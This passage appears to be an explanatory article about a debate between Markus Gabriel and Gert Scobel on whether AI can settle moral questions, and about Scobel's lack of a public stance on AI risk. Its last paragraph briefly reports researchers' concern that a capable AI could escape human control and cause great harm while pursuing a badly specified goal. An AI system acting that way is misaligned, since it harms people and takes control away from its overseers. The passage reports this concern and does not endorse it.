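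The debate lasted three hours. Bos (2026) reported on it for the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger*, a Cologne newspaper, in *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“* ("Kant Was an Imbecile"). According to the headline, Gabriel wants to leave moral questions to AI. Headlines tend to make a position sound stronger, and this one is Gabriel's, not Scobel's.

It also fits badly with the book the two men wrote together, in which Scobel argues that no higher standpoint exists for settling moral disputes. If he is right, AI does not have one either. AI could still collect more arguments than any round table, and perhaps detect when people contradict themselves, but someone would have to decide which arguments count for more.

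As of late 2026, Scobel does not appear to have taken a public position on the largest questions about AI risk, such as whether people could lose control of advanced systems, whether AI could cause a catastrophe and how governments should regulate it. The festival's announcement calls AI a revolution with consequences that nobody can yet predict, but those are the festival's words. His choice of guests doesn't show what he thinks either, since presenters also invite people they disagree with.

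The phrase "neither god nor enemy" comes closest to a statement about danger, but it describes an attitude towards AI and leaves open how large the risk is. Many researchers who worry about losing control of AI do not expect it to be hostile. They fear that a very capable system could do great harm while pursuing a goal its makers specified badly.
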